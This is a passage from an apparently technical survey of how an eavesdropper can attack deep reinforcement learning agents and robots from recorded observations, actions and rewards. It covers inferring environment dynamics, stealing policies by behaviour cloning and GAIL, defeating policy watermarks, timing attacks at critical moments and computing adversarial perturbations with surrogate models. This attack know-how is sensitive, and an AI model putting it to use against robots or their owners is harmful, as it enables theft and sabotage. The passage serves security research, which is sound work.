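| Search by reinforcement learning | 81.63% | 71.42% |
| Genetic algorithm | 89.55% | 95.83% |

On a grid of 49 cells, 95.83% accuracy means about two wrong cells and 89.55% about five. These percentages are less impressive given that random search, a crude method, also got most cells right. The genetic algorithm did better on the policy-gradient agents because action probabilities give more information than a single chosen action. An eavesdropper wouldn't receive those probabilities and would have to estimate them from repeated visits to the same state.

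An eavesdropper could try to query an imitation model instead of the policy itself. But the genetic algorithm compares policies across all states, and the imitation model would be unreliable in states missing from the recording. This robot's observations are distances to obstacles, so someone who overheard them along with its movements could map the places it visited, which may be easier. The genetic algorithm is more useful to someone who has access to the policy but no recording.

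### Identifying a robot with shadow policies

In a second attack, Pan and colleagues assumed that the attacker had a list of candidate environments and wanted to know which one had produced the policy. The candidates might be versions of a robot on the market, for example. The attacker trains its own *shadow policies* in each candidate environment and learns how their performance varies from one candidate to another:

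1. Train several shadow policies in each of the N candidate environments, with different random seeds.
2. Run every shadow policy repeatedly in all N environments, and record the mean and variance of its total reward in each.
3. Train a classifier to predict, from these 2N numbers, where a policy was trained.
4. Run the target policy in all N environments and give its 2N numbers to the classifier.

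Pan and colleagues tested the attack in four simulated environments. They trained 32 policies for each candidate, using eight to train the classifier and the rest to test it. The last column shows the accuracy of a random guess.

| Environment | What differed between candidates | Candidates | Accuracy | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | Torso density, joint friction or motor power | 6 | 81.3% | 16.7% |
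| Half-Cheetah, a two-legged robot | Torso density, joint friction or motor power | 6 | 82.3% | 16.7% |
| Bipedal Walker, a two-legged robot | Speed setting for the robot's hull | 9 | 88.9% | 11.1% |
| TORCS, a car-racing simulator | Friction of the road and other surfaces | 5 | 94.3% | 20% |

The classifier is necessary because a policy does not always do best in the environment where it was trained. In TORCS, a policy trained on a normal road did equally well on rough and very rough roads. The whole pattern of scores was more informative than the highest score. However, the true environment was always on the attacker's list, so the results don't show what would happen if it were missing.

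This attack also requires more than eavesdropping, because the attacker has to run the target policy in environments of its choice. A later privacy attack, described in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Temporally Correlated Data in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), assumes that the attacker sees only trajectories produced by the trained policy. However, that attacker tries to infer information about the policy's private training data, not the environment's dynamics.

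### Agents that accept many goals

Pan and colleagues' agents each pursued one fixed goal. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that accepts many different goals can reveal much more about its environment. The paper's method doesn't need a list of candidates or constraints on the layout. It assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that every state can be reached from every other and that the dynamics don't change.

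The method asks the agent to choose between bets. Suppose a version of the corridor robot follows instructions and can keep moving after it reaches cell 4. Its motor sometimes fails, and an outsider wants to know how often a right move from cell 2 succeeds. The outsider gives it a choice of two goals:

- start by moving left, then make 100 right moves from cell 2, of which at most 80 succeed;
- start by moving right, then make 100 right moves from cell 2, of which more than 80 succeed.

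If the success rate is 90%, a competent robot will start by moving right, because the second goal is far more likely to be achievable. The outsider repeats the question, raising the threshold each time. At around 90, the robot starts by moving left instead, which reveals the success rate. The outsider needs to see only the first action each time.

Richens and colleagues prove that the error of such an estimate is at most

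√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Here P is the true probability, n is the largest number of sub-goals that the agent can handle in sequence, and δ is its failure rate relative to the best possible agent. The choice above involves 201 sub-goals. The first is the opening move, and each of the 100 rounds that follow adds two, returning to cell 2 to move right and getting the required result. With P = 0.9 and δ = 0, the error is at most 0.03. In contrast, an agent that optimises only for the next state need not reveal anything about the probabilities.

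In a test with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered the dynamics with a low average error even though their agents failed completely at some goals. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) extended the proof to agents that choose at random and to agents that only partly observe their environment. Adding randomness to a capable agent's choices therefore makes the estimates less accurate but doesn't prevent this kind of recovery.

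In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that real agents are competent only in parts of their environment. They prove that an agent's choices reveal accurate probabilities for the transitions it handles well, but that a model built from its behaviour elsewhere must differ from the true dynamics. Their procedure for certifying a transition requires the true probability, so it would suit an owner checking an agent better than an outsider investigating one.

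All these results depend on choosing the agent's goals, which an eavesdropper cannot do. Some robots receive instructions over a network, so an eavesdropper might record many goals and the actions that followed. But an owner's everyday instructions are unlikely to include the carefully constructed choices that the proofs require.

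## How can the eavesdropper copy the agent's policy?

An eavesdropper who records observations and actions can train an imitation model to predict the agent's next action. Each recorded observation is an input, and the action that followed it is the correct answer. Researchers call this method *behaviour cloning*.

If the actions are discrete, such as left and right, the imitation model π̂ outputs a probability for each one. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss over the N recorded pairs:

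L = −(1/N) Σₜ log π̂(aₜ | sₜ)

The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the action the agent took. For example, the corridor robot moves right 90% of the time. In cell 2, the lowest possible average loss is 0.33, when the model gives right a probability of 90% and left 10%. A model that gave right 99% would have a loss of 0.47, because the penalty for each left move would be so large. Cross-entropy therefore leads the imitation model to the agent's real probabilities, whereas the next-state model trained with squared error could only predict cell 2.8, which doesn't exist.

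Inkawhich and colleagues note that for continuous actions, such as steering angles, the imitation model would become a regression model, which predicts a number. If it were trained with squared error, the averaging problem would return. For example, if a vehicle passes an obstacle equally often on the left and on the right, the prediction with the lowest error is to drive straight into it.

### The training recipe

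Inkawhich and colleagues trained each imitation model on successive buffers of 100,000 examples, making 30 passes (epochs) through each buffer in batches of 64. They needed about 53 buffers to reach 2.5 million updates. They found this much faster than training on each observation only as it arrived. They trained their other surrogates the same way, using the next frame or the later rewards as the label instead of the action.

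Inkawhich and colleagues deliberately gave the imitation model a different network design from the targets, because an eavesdropper wouldn't know the target's architecture. They used the small network that Mnih and colleagues introduced in 2013. However, the imitation model received the same four shrunken greyscale frames as the target, which made copying easier than it would be for someone who intercepted raw camera images and had to guess how the owner processed them.

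### Why a good match on the recording may not be enough

An imitation model that predicts 99.9% of the recorded actions correctly may still perform badly when it controls a robot, because the recording contains only situations the target encountered. Suppose the corridor had a side room that the target never entered. If the model turned into that room by mistake, its observations would be unlike any in its training data, and its next actions could easily be wrong too.

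Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how bad this can get. Let e be the copy's error rate in situations that the target encounters, T the number of steps in the task, and J the expected total cost, where each step costs between 0 and 1. Then

J(copy) ≤ J(target) + T²e

With an error rate of 0.001 and a task of 100 steps, the excess cost is at most 100² × 0.001 = 10. Doubling the task length quadruples this limit.

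*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains the square informally. The first mistake comes at step t with probability e(1 − e)ᵗ⁻¹. If the copy never recovers, it loses reward on all the remaining T − t + 1 steps. A longer task therefore gives the copy more chances to make a first mistake and more steps on which to lose reward afterward. The table compares the bound with this scenario and with a copy that recovers at once, losing only one step's reward per mistake, all at an error rate of 0.001.

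| Steps in the task | Upper bound on excess cost | Never recovers from first mistake | Each mistake costs one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 200 | 40 | 18.8 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 368 | 1 |

The last two columns differ by far more than any likely improvement in the error rate, so the danger depends mostly on whether the copy can recover from its mistakes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) proposed a method for teaching it to recover, called DAgger, in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. DAgger lets the copy act, asks the expert what it would have done in each situation the copy reached, and adds the answers to the training data. An eavesdropper cannot use DAgger because it can neither let the copy act nor question the expert.

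This disadvantage may be smaller than it looks. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analyzed cloning with the cross-entropy loss for a given number of recorded episodes instead of a given error rate. They proved that the copy's shortfall in reward need grow only in proportion to the episode length T if the target is deterministic and follows the same policy at every step, and the copy's network can represent that policy. If the total reward in an episode has a fixed limit, the shortfall need not grow with T at all. In tests on the Atari game BeamRider and a simulated walking robot, longer episodes did not make the copies worse relative to the target.

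An eavesdropper can't check the last of those conditions without knowing the target's architecture, and the target may not be deterministic either. For targets that choose actions at random, Foster and colleagues proved that growth with the square of T is sometimes unavoidable. A DQN agent, which normally takes its highest-valued action, could therefore be easier to copy than a PPO agent that samples its actions.

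A copy can do much worse when actions are continuous. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that the ratio of a copy's error when it acts to its error on the recording can grow exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen even if the target moves smoothly and small disturbances to the robot die away on their own. The proof uses two possible robots, each with its own expert, and the eavesdropper cannot tell from the recording which robot produced it. Each expert keeps its own robot stable but would make the other unstable, so a copy that matches the recording risks amplifying its own small errors.

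The result covers any method that learns only from recordings and produces a simple, smooth policy. It describes a worst case, and Foster and colleagues' walking robot also had continuous actions. Simchowitz and colleagues also found ways around the problem for systems that are stable on their own. In their simulation, copies that generated actions with a diffusion model made smaller errors than ordinary clones, and copies that carried out four or eight actions at a time made even smaller ones. Some robots receive their actions from a server in such chunks, so an eavesdropper on that connection would record training data in a form that helps with copying.

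They also proved that plain cloning works well if the target's recorded paths are varied enough. Noise in the target's movements might therefore help an eavesdropper by showing how the target recovers from small deviations. This complicates several researchers' suggestion of adding randomness to make a policy harder to copy.

### A copy that never acts

Compounding error matters less if the attacker uses the copy only to compute perturbations. The target still chooses the actions, so at the start of an attack the observations come from the kinds of situations in the recording. A wrong prediction at one step doesn't affect which observation the copy receives next. At an error rate of 0.001, the attacker should expect one wrong prediction per 1,000 steps, however long the task is.

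Once the attack starts to work, the misled target gets into situations it would normally avoid, where the imitation model has little or no training data. But by then the attacker has already done some harm, and the target may be unreliable in those situations too.

For a perturbation computed on the copy to transfer, the copy must react to changes in the same pixels as the target, which the error rate doesn't measure. Two models could agree on every recorded action while one followed the ball in Pong and the other followed the paddle. Inkawhich and colleagues could not train for this agreement directly without the target's parameters, so they relied on the similarity of the two tasks. Their imitation models produced the most effective attacks of any surrogate an eavesdropper could train.

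### How much recording a copy needs

Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, tested how an attack depends on the length of the recording. Their targets played CartPole, in which the agent keeps a pole upright by pushing a cart left or right, and had learned by DQN, PPO or A2C, which, like PPO, learns a policy directly. The attacker observed 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 steps of each target's play, including the rewards.

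The attacker then used deep Q-learning from demonstrations. In the first stage, a network learns action values from the recording. Part of its loss pushes the value of the recorded action above those of the alternatives by a set margin, because the recorded rewards give little information about actions the target didn't take. In the second stage, the copy keeps learning by trial and error. Behzadan and Hsu gave the attacker a replica of the environment for this, and the copies trained for 100,000 steps. An SRA eavesdropper could complete only the first stage.

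In one experiment, the attacker trained another agent to decide when to perturb the target, using the copy's action values as a guide. With an average of 6 to 11 perturbations per episode, the attacker reduced the targets' reward by at least 477 points, where a full episode lasts 500 steps. The length of the recording made little difference. However, Behzadan and Hsu assumed that every perturbation would make the target take the action that the copy rated worst, so the experiment tested the attacker's timing but not whether a real perturbation would work.

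A second experiment tested real perturbations, computed on the copy and then shown to the target. The table gives the average number of these perturbations per 500-step episode that changed the target's action.

| Steps recorded | DQN target | A2C target | PPO target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 175.1 | 156.4 | 173.9 |
| 2,500 | 78.2 | 151.5 | 113.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.3 | 21.6 | 74.7 |

The length of the recording mattered a great deal here. With 1,000 recorded steps, fewer than 1% of the DQN target's decisions changed, so the near-total losses in the first experiment depended on assuming that perturbations always work. Even 5,000 steps is a very short recording compared with the millions of examples that Inkawhich and colleagues used, but a CartPole observation has only four numbers.

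### Stealing a policy to use it

*Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two standards for a copied policy. *Accuracy* means earning about as much reward as the original, and *fidelity* means choosing the same actions with about the same probabilities, including the original's mistakes. If a robot can reach its goal by two equally short routes and the original policy takes one, a copy that takes the other is accurate but not faithful.

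A competitor who wants a working product needs accuracy, while fidelity is more useful to someone looking for the target's weaknesses. An eavesdropper can estimate fidelity by setting aside part of the recording and testing the copy on it. They can't measure accuracy, because that requires letting the copy act and adding up its rewards.

Chen and colleagues' attacker can run the target in its normal environment and observe what it does, but doesn't know its design or how it learned. The attack begins by identifying the learning algorithm:

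1. Train 50 shadow agents with each of five algorithms in the target's environment, keeping only agents that perform well.
2. Record 50 action sequences from each agent, 12,500 in all.
3. Train a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one item at a time, to name the algorithm behind each sequence.
4. Give the network a sequence of the target's actions.

On CartPole, with sequences of 200 actions, the classifier was right 82.4% of the time on average, against 20% for a random guess. It identified PPO in 99% of cases and DQN in 95%, but ACER in only 54%. These figures may be somewhat too high because Chen and colleagues divided the sequences at random into training and test sets. Sequences from one agent could appear in both, so the classifier might have learned to recognise individual agents. But it also averaged 78% to 80% on agents trained with different settings, and 72% on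 agents with an extra network layer, which suggests that it had learned something about the algorithms themselves.

Chen and colleagues made the copy using *generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL), which trains two networks against each other. The first is the copy, which acts in the environment. The second learns to distinguish the copy's sequences of observations and actions from the target's, while the copy learns to produce sequences that are harder to distinguish. Because the copy experiences the results of its own mistakes during training, it can learn to avoid the compounding errors of a simple clone. Chen and colleagues repeated the process until a copy earned as much reward as the target.

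They reported 100% performance accuracy and 97% fidelity. The 100% means that the attack produced a copy that earned the same reward as the target, though in one run this took two attempts. The 97% comes from a PPO target and is the share of compared states in which the two agents' action probabilities differed by less than 0.05 in Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure that is zero for identical probabilities. It is not the share of states in which the agents chose the same action. Both results are for CartPole, which has just two actions, so they are weak evidence about copying a robot's policy.

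Copies trained with a different algorithm from the target's rarely earned high rewards. An eavesdropper might learn which algorithm the target used, but could not then use it as Chen and colleagues did, because most of their attack takes place in the target's environment.

| Step | What it requires | Possible with a recording alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning, as in Inkawhich and colleagues | Observations and actions | Yes |
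| Learning action values from a recording, as in Behzadan and Hsu | Observations, actions and rewards | Yes |
| Improving the copy by trial and error, as in Behzadan and Hsu | A replica environment with rewards | No |
| Training shadow agents, as in Chen and colleagues | The environment with rewards | No |
| Naming the algorithm with a finished classifier | A sequence of the target's actions | Yes |
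| GAIL | The environment | No |
| Selecting a copy that earns as much as the target | The environment with rewards | No |

An attacker who can query the target with any observation, but has no access to its environment, may not know which observations it normally receives. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, reports a method called Stealthy Imitation that gradually steers the queries towards those observations. An eavesdropper already has them in its recording. The survey describes research on extracting reinforcement learning policies as still limited.

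### Theft as a harm in itself

Copying a policy can hurt its owner even if nobody attacks the original. *Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking* (Amir, Flageat and Prorok, 2025) describes trained policies as a new form of intellectual property, often the product of large investments. A competitor with a good copy would avoid much of that cost. The owner might not notice the copying, since recording the agent doesn't change how it runs.

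The most valuable policies may be the hardest to copy this way. Amir and colleagues point out that developers often train such policies on large, varied sets of private data, perhaps from many kinds of robot. An eavesdropper who records one or a few robots sees only a small part of what the policy can do. A policy cloned from a warehouse robot might work in that warehouse but fail in another.

Owners can try to make theft provable with a *watermark*, a hidden pattern in the policy's behaviour that only they know how to detect. Amir and colleagues hid one in the small random variations that many policies add to their movements. A secret key determines the variations, which otherwise look like ordinary noise. In tests that included a real wheeled robot, they detected the pattern from outside using motion capture or, in simulation, video. They acknowledge that training a new policy on the original's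 behaviour might remove the watermark.

Chen and colleagues copied CartPole agents that were watermarked to respond to five artificial states with a fixed series of actions. They made the copies using only normal play, in which those states never occurred. The copies performed as well as the originals in the normal task but responded differently to the artificial states.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models*, tested a subtler mark on modern robot policies, which turn random noise into a sequence of movements. The owner replaces the noise with numbers generated from a secret key, and can later estimate the noise from the robot's movements and check it against the key. With 16 recorded runs, Liu and colleagues detected the mark every time in unaltered policies, with the false alarm rate set to 1%. But when they trained a new policy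 on the marked one's behaviour, detection scores fell to 0.504 and 0.508 for the two models tested, where 0.5 is chance, because the copy generated its own noise without using the key.

A less hidden mark partly survived copying. Liu and colleagues used the robot's current state to choose one of a few biases in the noise, which created a repeatable pattern for the copy to learn. Detection scores were between 0.74 and 0.87. This version no longer guaranteed, as the original did, that the noise looks ordinary, and it allowed far fewer keys. A careful thief also has some chance of finding a mark that a copy can learn from normal behaviour.

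These watermarks are therefore better at catching someone who resells the original policy than at catching an eavesdropper, who always has to train a new one. Close resemblance might be better evidence of copying. Chen and colleagues found that stolen copies behaved almost identically to the target, while agents trained independently with the same algorithm behaved quite differently. An owner could check whether a suspected copy makes the same unusual choices as the original. But if a task has only one good way to act, two developers working independently might produce policies that are just as similar.

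## What does an overheard reward signal add?

An imitation model predicts an agent's actions but not the reward that follows. A value model predicts how much discounted reward will follow an observation. To train one, an eavesdropper needs the rewards but not the actions.

### Fitting returns to observations

Inkawhich and colleagues trained their value models on complete episodes:

1. Record each observation and the reward that follows it until the episode ends.
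2. Work backwards from the last step to calculate the return at each one.
3. Standardise the returns by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation.
4. Train a network to predict the standardised return from the observation.

The network had the same design as the imitation model, but with a single output instead of one per action. Training minimised the Huber loss, which for a prediction error e is usually

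L(e) = e²/2 if |e| ≤ 1, and |e| − 1/2 otherwise

An error of 5 gives a Huber loss of 4.5, compared with 12.5 if the squared formula applied throughout, so a few outlier episodes can't dominate the training. But the model may underrate rare successes. If an observation leads to a standardised return of 5 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, the average return is 0.5, but the prediction with the lowest Huber loss is about 0.11.

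### What the robot is trying to reach

In the corridor, an SR eavesdropper records (cell 1, −1), (cell 2, −1), (cell 3, 10). With γ = 0.9, the returns are 6.2, 8 and 10. These are the cells' true values under the policy of always moving right, and the eavesdropper found them without seeing an action or knowing how the robot moves. Standardising them gives −1.20, −0.04 and 1.25.

The values rise towards cell 4, so the eavesdropper can tell that the robot is trying to get there. If entering cell 4 had caused a crash with a reward of −10, the robot's movements would have looked the same, but all three values would have been −10. The sizes of the rewards also reveal that one delivery is worth ten moves, a trade-off the owner may want to keep private.

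The eavesdropper has to guess γ, since the agent doesn't transmit it. A wrong guess may do little harm. With γ = 0.5, the values would be 1, 4 and 10, which are in the same order. But with γ = 0, cells 1 and 2 would both have a value of −1, and the model would no longer show that cell 2 is closer to the goal.

A value model also relies on different parts of an image than a policy model does. In Seaquest, Inkawhich and colleagues found that it relied more on surrounding objects that could lead to reward than on the submarine. This helps reveal the agent's aims but makes the model a less direct stand-in for the policy.

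### What the values leave out

The values depend on the policy in the recording. If the robot moved left 10% of the time, the same procedure would converge on about 5.3, 7.2 and 9.5 for the three cells. An eavesdropper could not learn these numbers from a recording of the first robot, which always moves right.

An eavesdropper can sometimes use recordings of one policy to estimate the values of another. *Monte Carlo Methods*, another chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, explains *importance sampling*, which weights each recorded return by how much more or less likely the other policy was to make the same choices. For example, the robot that moves right 90% of the time makes three right moves in a row with probability 0.729. To estimate the values of always moving right, the eavesdropper would give such a run a weight of 1/0.729, or about 1.37, and any run with a left move a weight of zero.

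This requires the probabilities of the actions, which an SR eavesdropper doesn't have. It also requires *coverage*, meaning that the recorded agent at least sometimes takes each action the other policy would take. A robot that always moves right provides no coverage for a policy that sometimes moves left.

A recording also lacks the rewards of untried actions, for the same reason. This robot never moves left from cell 2, so a recording of it would be the same even if that move brought a reward of 50.

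A return also combines the effects of everything that happened after an observation. If a robot in cell 2 moves left once before heading for the goal, an SR eavesdropper can see that the detour lowered the return, but not whether the robot chose it or a faulty motor caused it. Assigning credit to an action requires knowing what the alternatives would have led to. Inkawhich and colleagues point out that the agent learned this through repeated trial and error, whereas the surrogates have data from only one policy.

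### Why sparse and noisy rewards are hard to learn from

The corridor is an easy case because every episode gives the same returns. When returns vary by chance, the eavesdropper must average over many episodes. The typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes, so halving it takes four times as many.

*Monte Carlo Methods* uses blackjack to illustrate the problem. The only reward comes at the end of a game, and the chapter's version has just 200 states. After 10,000 simulated games, the estimates for hands with a usable ace were still irregular because such hands are less common. After 500,000 games, the approximation was very good. A researcher with a simulator can easily play that many games, but an eavesdropper has to wait for the target to play them.

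The number of observations can overstate how informative a recording is. If an episode has 1,000 steps and one reward at the end, the eavesdropper gets 1,000 training examples but only one outcome. Without discounting, all 1,000 observations get the same label, including those just before and just after a disastrous mistake.

Language models that learn to solve mathematics problems face this difficulty in an extreme form. The agent writes its reasoning one token (a word or part of a word) at a time but gets a reward only for the final answer. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, tested whether value models could correctly predict if a stretch of reasoning had raised or lowered the chance of success. To estimate the actual change, they ran the language model many times from the points before and after each stretch. In one example, a false claim reduced the chance of success by 99 percentage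 points, while the value model predicted a rise of about 4 points.

In the test closest to an eavesdropper's situation, Wang and colleagues kept the language model fixed and trained only the value models. Two standard designs predicted the direction of change correctly 50.5% and 50.7% of the time. A new design, which builds up each value from a series of small changes, was right 52.7% of the time. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) similarly found that value networks barely beat chance at ranking alternative next steps. It got better estimates by returning to intermediate points and averaging the results of several fresh attempts. An eavesdropper can't do that because it can't restart the target from a chosen state.

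Atari games usually give rewards more often, so these figures probably exaggerate the difficulty in Atari. But Inkawhich and colleagues also blame sparse and variable rewards for the weakness of their value models. A value model may be accurate enough to show roughly which states are good, but too inaccurate to compare two actions that lead to similar states.

### Using all three signals to find critical moments

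Comparing actions matters to an attacker who wants to perturb only a few observations to avoid detection. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from Pong. A perturbation had no effect on the reward when the ball was far from the paddle, but one made just before the ball arrived changed the agent's move from up to down, and the agent missed the ball.

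Lin and colleagues measured how much a moment mattered by how strongly the agent preferred its best action to its worst. For a DQN agent, they converted the action values into probabilities with the *softmax* function, which gives higher values higher probabilities, and subtracted the lowest probability from the highest. Calculating this difference requires access to the target's own network.

An imitation model would be a poor substitute because it learns how predictable a choice is, not how much depends on it. If the corridor robot always moves right, a good imitation model gives that action a probability of nearly 100% in every cell, so the measure is close to 1 everywhere. A DQN agent's recorded actions also don't show which choices were close, because the agent takes its highest-valued action however small the advantage.

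Inkawhich and colleagues instead combined two surrogates that an SRA eavesdropper can train. At each step, the attacker does the following:

1. For every possible action a, predict the next state f(s, a) with the action-conditioned next-state model.
2. Score each predicted state with the value model: vₐ = V̂(f(s, a)).
3. Convert the scores into shares with softmax: pₐ = exp(vₐ) / Σₖ exp(vₖ).
4. Calculate the spread, c(s) = max pₐ − min pₐ.
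5. Perturb the observation if the spread is at least β, a threshold the attacker chooses. Otherwise leave it alone.

Suppose the corridor recording includes a few exploratory left moves, enough to train the next-state model but too few to change the values noticeably. In cell 2, a right move leads to cell 3, with a value of 10, and a left move leads to cell 1, with a value of 6.2. Softmax turns these values into 0.978 and 0.022, so the spread is about 0.96. In cell 1, a right move leads to cell 2, with a value of 8, and a left move keeps the robot in cell 1, with a value of 6.2. The spread is about 0.72. With a threshold of 0.9, the attacker would wait until the robot reached cell 2, where a wrong move does lose more reward.

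### The reward missing from the published rule

The rule fails at cell 3. Moving right completes the delivery and earns the reward of 10, but cell 4 has a value of 0 because no reward follows it. Moving left leads to cell 2, which has a value of 8. The rule ranks moving left higher because it scores only the value of the next state and leaves out the reward for getting there.

An action's score should be the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state, r + γV(s′), as in textbook one-step lookahead. The table compares the published rule with this correction, using unstandardised values.

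| Cell | Published scores (right, left) | Published spread | Corrected scores (right, left) | Corrected spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8, 6.2 | 0.72 | 6.2, 4.58 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 10, 6.2 | 0.96 | 8, 4.58 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0, 8 | 0.999 | 10, 6.2 | 0.96 |

The published spread in cell 3 is still large, so the attacker would perturb the right observation even though the ranking is reversed. The reversal doesn't affect the attack if the attacker uses the scores only for timing and computes the perturbation with an imitation model. But Lin and colleagues also steered the agent towards its least preferred action. An attacker who did this with the published scores would push the robot to complete its delivery.

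The timing can also go wrong. Suppose that after each delivery someone puts the robot back in cell 2 and it keeps working. Both moves from cell 3 now lead to cell 2, so the published spread is zero, although one move earns 10 and the other loses 1. This flaw matters less if rewards lag behind the actions that cause them. In Pong, for example, the agent loses the point some time after it misplaces the paddle, so the value of the next state can already reflect the coming loss.

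An SRA eavesdropper could correct the rule by training another surrogate to predict the reward from the observation and action. It has the data it needs to do this for the actions the agent sometimes takes.

The scale of the rewards also affects how an attacker should interpret the measure. Lin and colleagues divided DQN action values by an adjustable constant before applying softmax, but the snooping rule has no such constant. If the owner used rewards of 1 and −0.1 instead of 10 and −1 for the same task, the spread in cell 2 would fall from 0.96 to 0.19. Standardising the returns largely solves this problem, giving a spread of about 0.84 with either set of rewards.

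The number of actions also affects the spread. If 17 of 18 possible actions were equally good and the last was fatal, each good action would get a share of about 0.06, so the spread would be only about 0.06. The measure is better at finding moments when only one action works than moments when only one action must be avoided.

### Critical moments without recorded actions

An eavesdropper may not need all three signals to find critical moments. Liu, Zhuge and colleagues (2023) found them using only observations and the total return of each episode in *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos*. One network learned to predict the return from a video of the episode. A second learned to select as few frames as possible while keeping the prediction accurate and leaving the other frames useless for predicting the return.

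Liu and colleagues tested the selection on 200-frame episodes of Pong by interfering with the agent's action in the 30 highest-ranked states. The agent's win rate fell by 78 percentage points, or by 86 when the training videos came from several policies. An earlier method, which also used the actions and the agent's parameters, lowered it by 65 points. This is good evidence that rewards and observations contain much of the information about timing, but they altered the actions directly, so the result doesn't show how well perturbing observations would work. A selection network trained on one policy did worse than random timing against other agents, lowering their win rates by 31 to 40 points, while random timing lowered them by 50 to 63.

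An eavesdropper can use rewards to learn how to improve on the recorded behaviour even when the actions are missing. In *Action-Free Offline-to-Online RL via Discretised State Policies*, Neggatu, Houssineau and Montana (2026) trained a model on observations, rewards and next observations to learn the value of making each measurement in the observation rise, fall or stay about the same. In the corridor, if the recording shows the cell number both increasing and decreasing from 2, such a model could learn that increasing it is better, without knowing that the robot has moves called left and right.

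The benefit depended on how good the recorded agent was. The table gives results for a simulated two-legged walker, on a scale where an expert scores about 100.

| Recorded behaviour | Imitation with known actions | Learning from rewards without actions |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed quality, from an agent still learning | 23.5 | 84.8 |
| Expert | 108.2 | 108.1 |

Someone who snoops on a finished agent is usually in the second situation, where copying already works well and leaves little to improve. The tests also relied on a separate expert-level model to turn the desired changes into actions. Without it, Neggatu and colleagues had to learn which actions produce those changes by interacting with the environment, which an SR eavesdropper can't do. An SRA eavesdropper could learn this from the recorded actions.

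### Training a new agent inside the recording

With enough varied data, observations, actions and rewards can together partly replace access to the environment. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained an agent called Dreamer 4 to play the video game Minecraft from recordings, without interacting with the game during training. They trained a model of how the game responds to actions, then used the recordings to train a policy and a reward model. The policy then practised inside the game model, where the reward model scored its attempts and a value model estimated future rewards. Dreamer 4 learned to obtain diamonds, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

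Dreamer 4 shows that recordings can sometimes provide a practice environment, which the snooping threat models assume the eavesdropper lacks. However, Hafner and colleagues used recordings of people playing, which probably include a wider range of actions and mistakes than the repetitive behaviour of a fully trained agent.

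## How much harm did surrogate models do to Atari-playing agents?

In 2019, Inkawhich and colleagues trained imitation, value and next-state models on recordings of DQN and PPO agents playing Atari games, a standard test bed at the time. They used each model to compute perturbations and measured how far the agents' scores fell.

### From a surrogate to a perturbation

A network's *loss* measures how far its output is from a given label, and training changes the network to lower it. The *gradient* of the loss with respect to the image has one number for each pixel value, the rate at which the loss would rise if that pixel became brighter. An attacker changes the image to raise the loss.

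The *fast gradient method* does this in a single step. For an image x, a label y and a loss J, Inkawhich and colleagues used two versions, named after the way each measures the size of the perturbation:

L∞: x* = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

L2: x* = x + ε · ∇ₓJ(x, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(x, y)‖₂

The L∞ version moves every pixel by the same amount, ε, up or down. The L2 version limits the length of the perturbation (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) and changes pixels with larger gradients more.

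Suppose the corridor robot's camera has only two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and the robot's preference for right over left is 3x₁ − 4x₂. With ε = 0.1, the L∞ version darkens the first pixel by 0.1 and brightens the second by 0.1, which lowers the preference by 0.7. The L2 version darkens the first by 0.06 and brightens the second by 0.08, which lowers it by 0.5.

Inkawhich and colleagues illustrate the method on a Pong image with ε = 0.03 for L∞ and ε = 2.4 for L2. A change of 0.03 is about 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, so 8-bit storage would preserve it. Applied to all 28,224 pixel values, it has an L2 norm of about 5. The L2 perturbation was therefore less than half as large by that measure, but more concentrated.

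The formulas need a label, but the attacker doesn't know which action is correct. Like Huang and colleagues, Inkawhich and colleagues assumed that the surrogate was well trained and used its output as the label. If an imitation model gives "right" a probability of 70%, the label is "right". Rounding the output is necessary because a label of 70% right and 30% left would match the output exactly, and the gradient would be zero.

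Value and next-state models predict numbers, which can't be rounded to a single choice, so Inkawhich and colleagues added a small constant to the output instead. If the constant is positive, raising a value model's loss means lowering the predicted value, so the perturbation makes the situation look worse than it is. Adding the same positive constant to every pixel of a predicted frame leads to a perturbation that makes the predicted frame darker overall. Unlike a perturbation from an imitation model, neither of these aims directly at the agent's choice of action.

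### Why a surrogate for a different task might work

The usual explanation for transfer is that two models switch between answers at similar inputs. A next-state model outputs an image rather than an action, so it shares no such switching points with the agent. Inkawhich and colleagues proposed that transfer can occur without them if the surrogate's task is related to the agent's, because the surrogate will then learn to use similar parts of the image and its gradient will have a similar shape.

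They expressed this as a quantity that an ideal surrogate M would minimise, given a target agent T:

(1/N) Σᵢ ‖∇ₓJ_M(xᵢ, yᵢ) − c∇ₓJ_T(xᵢ, zᵢ)‖

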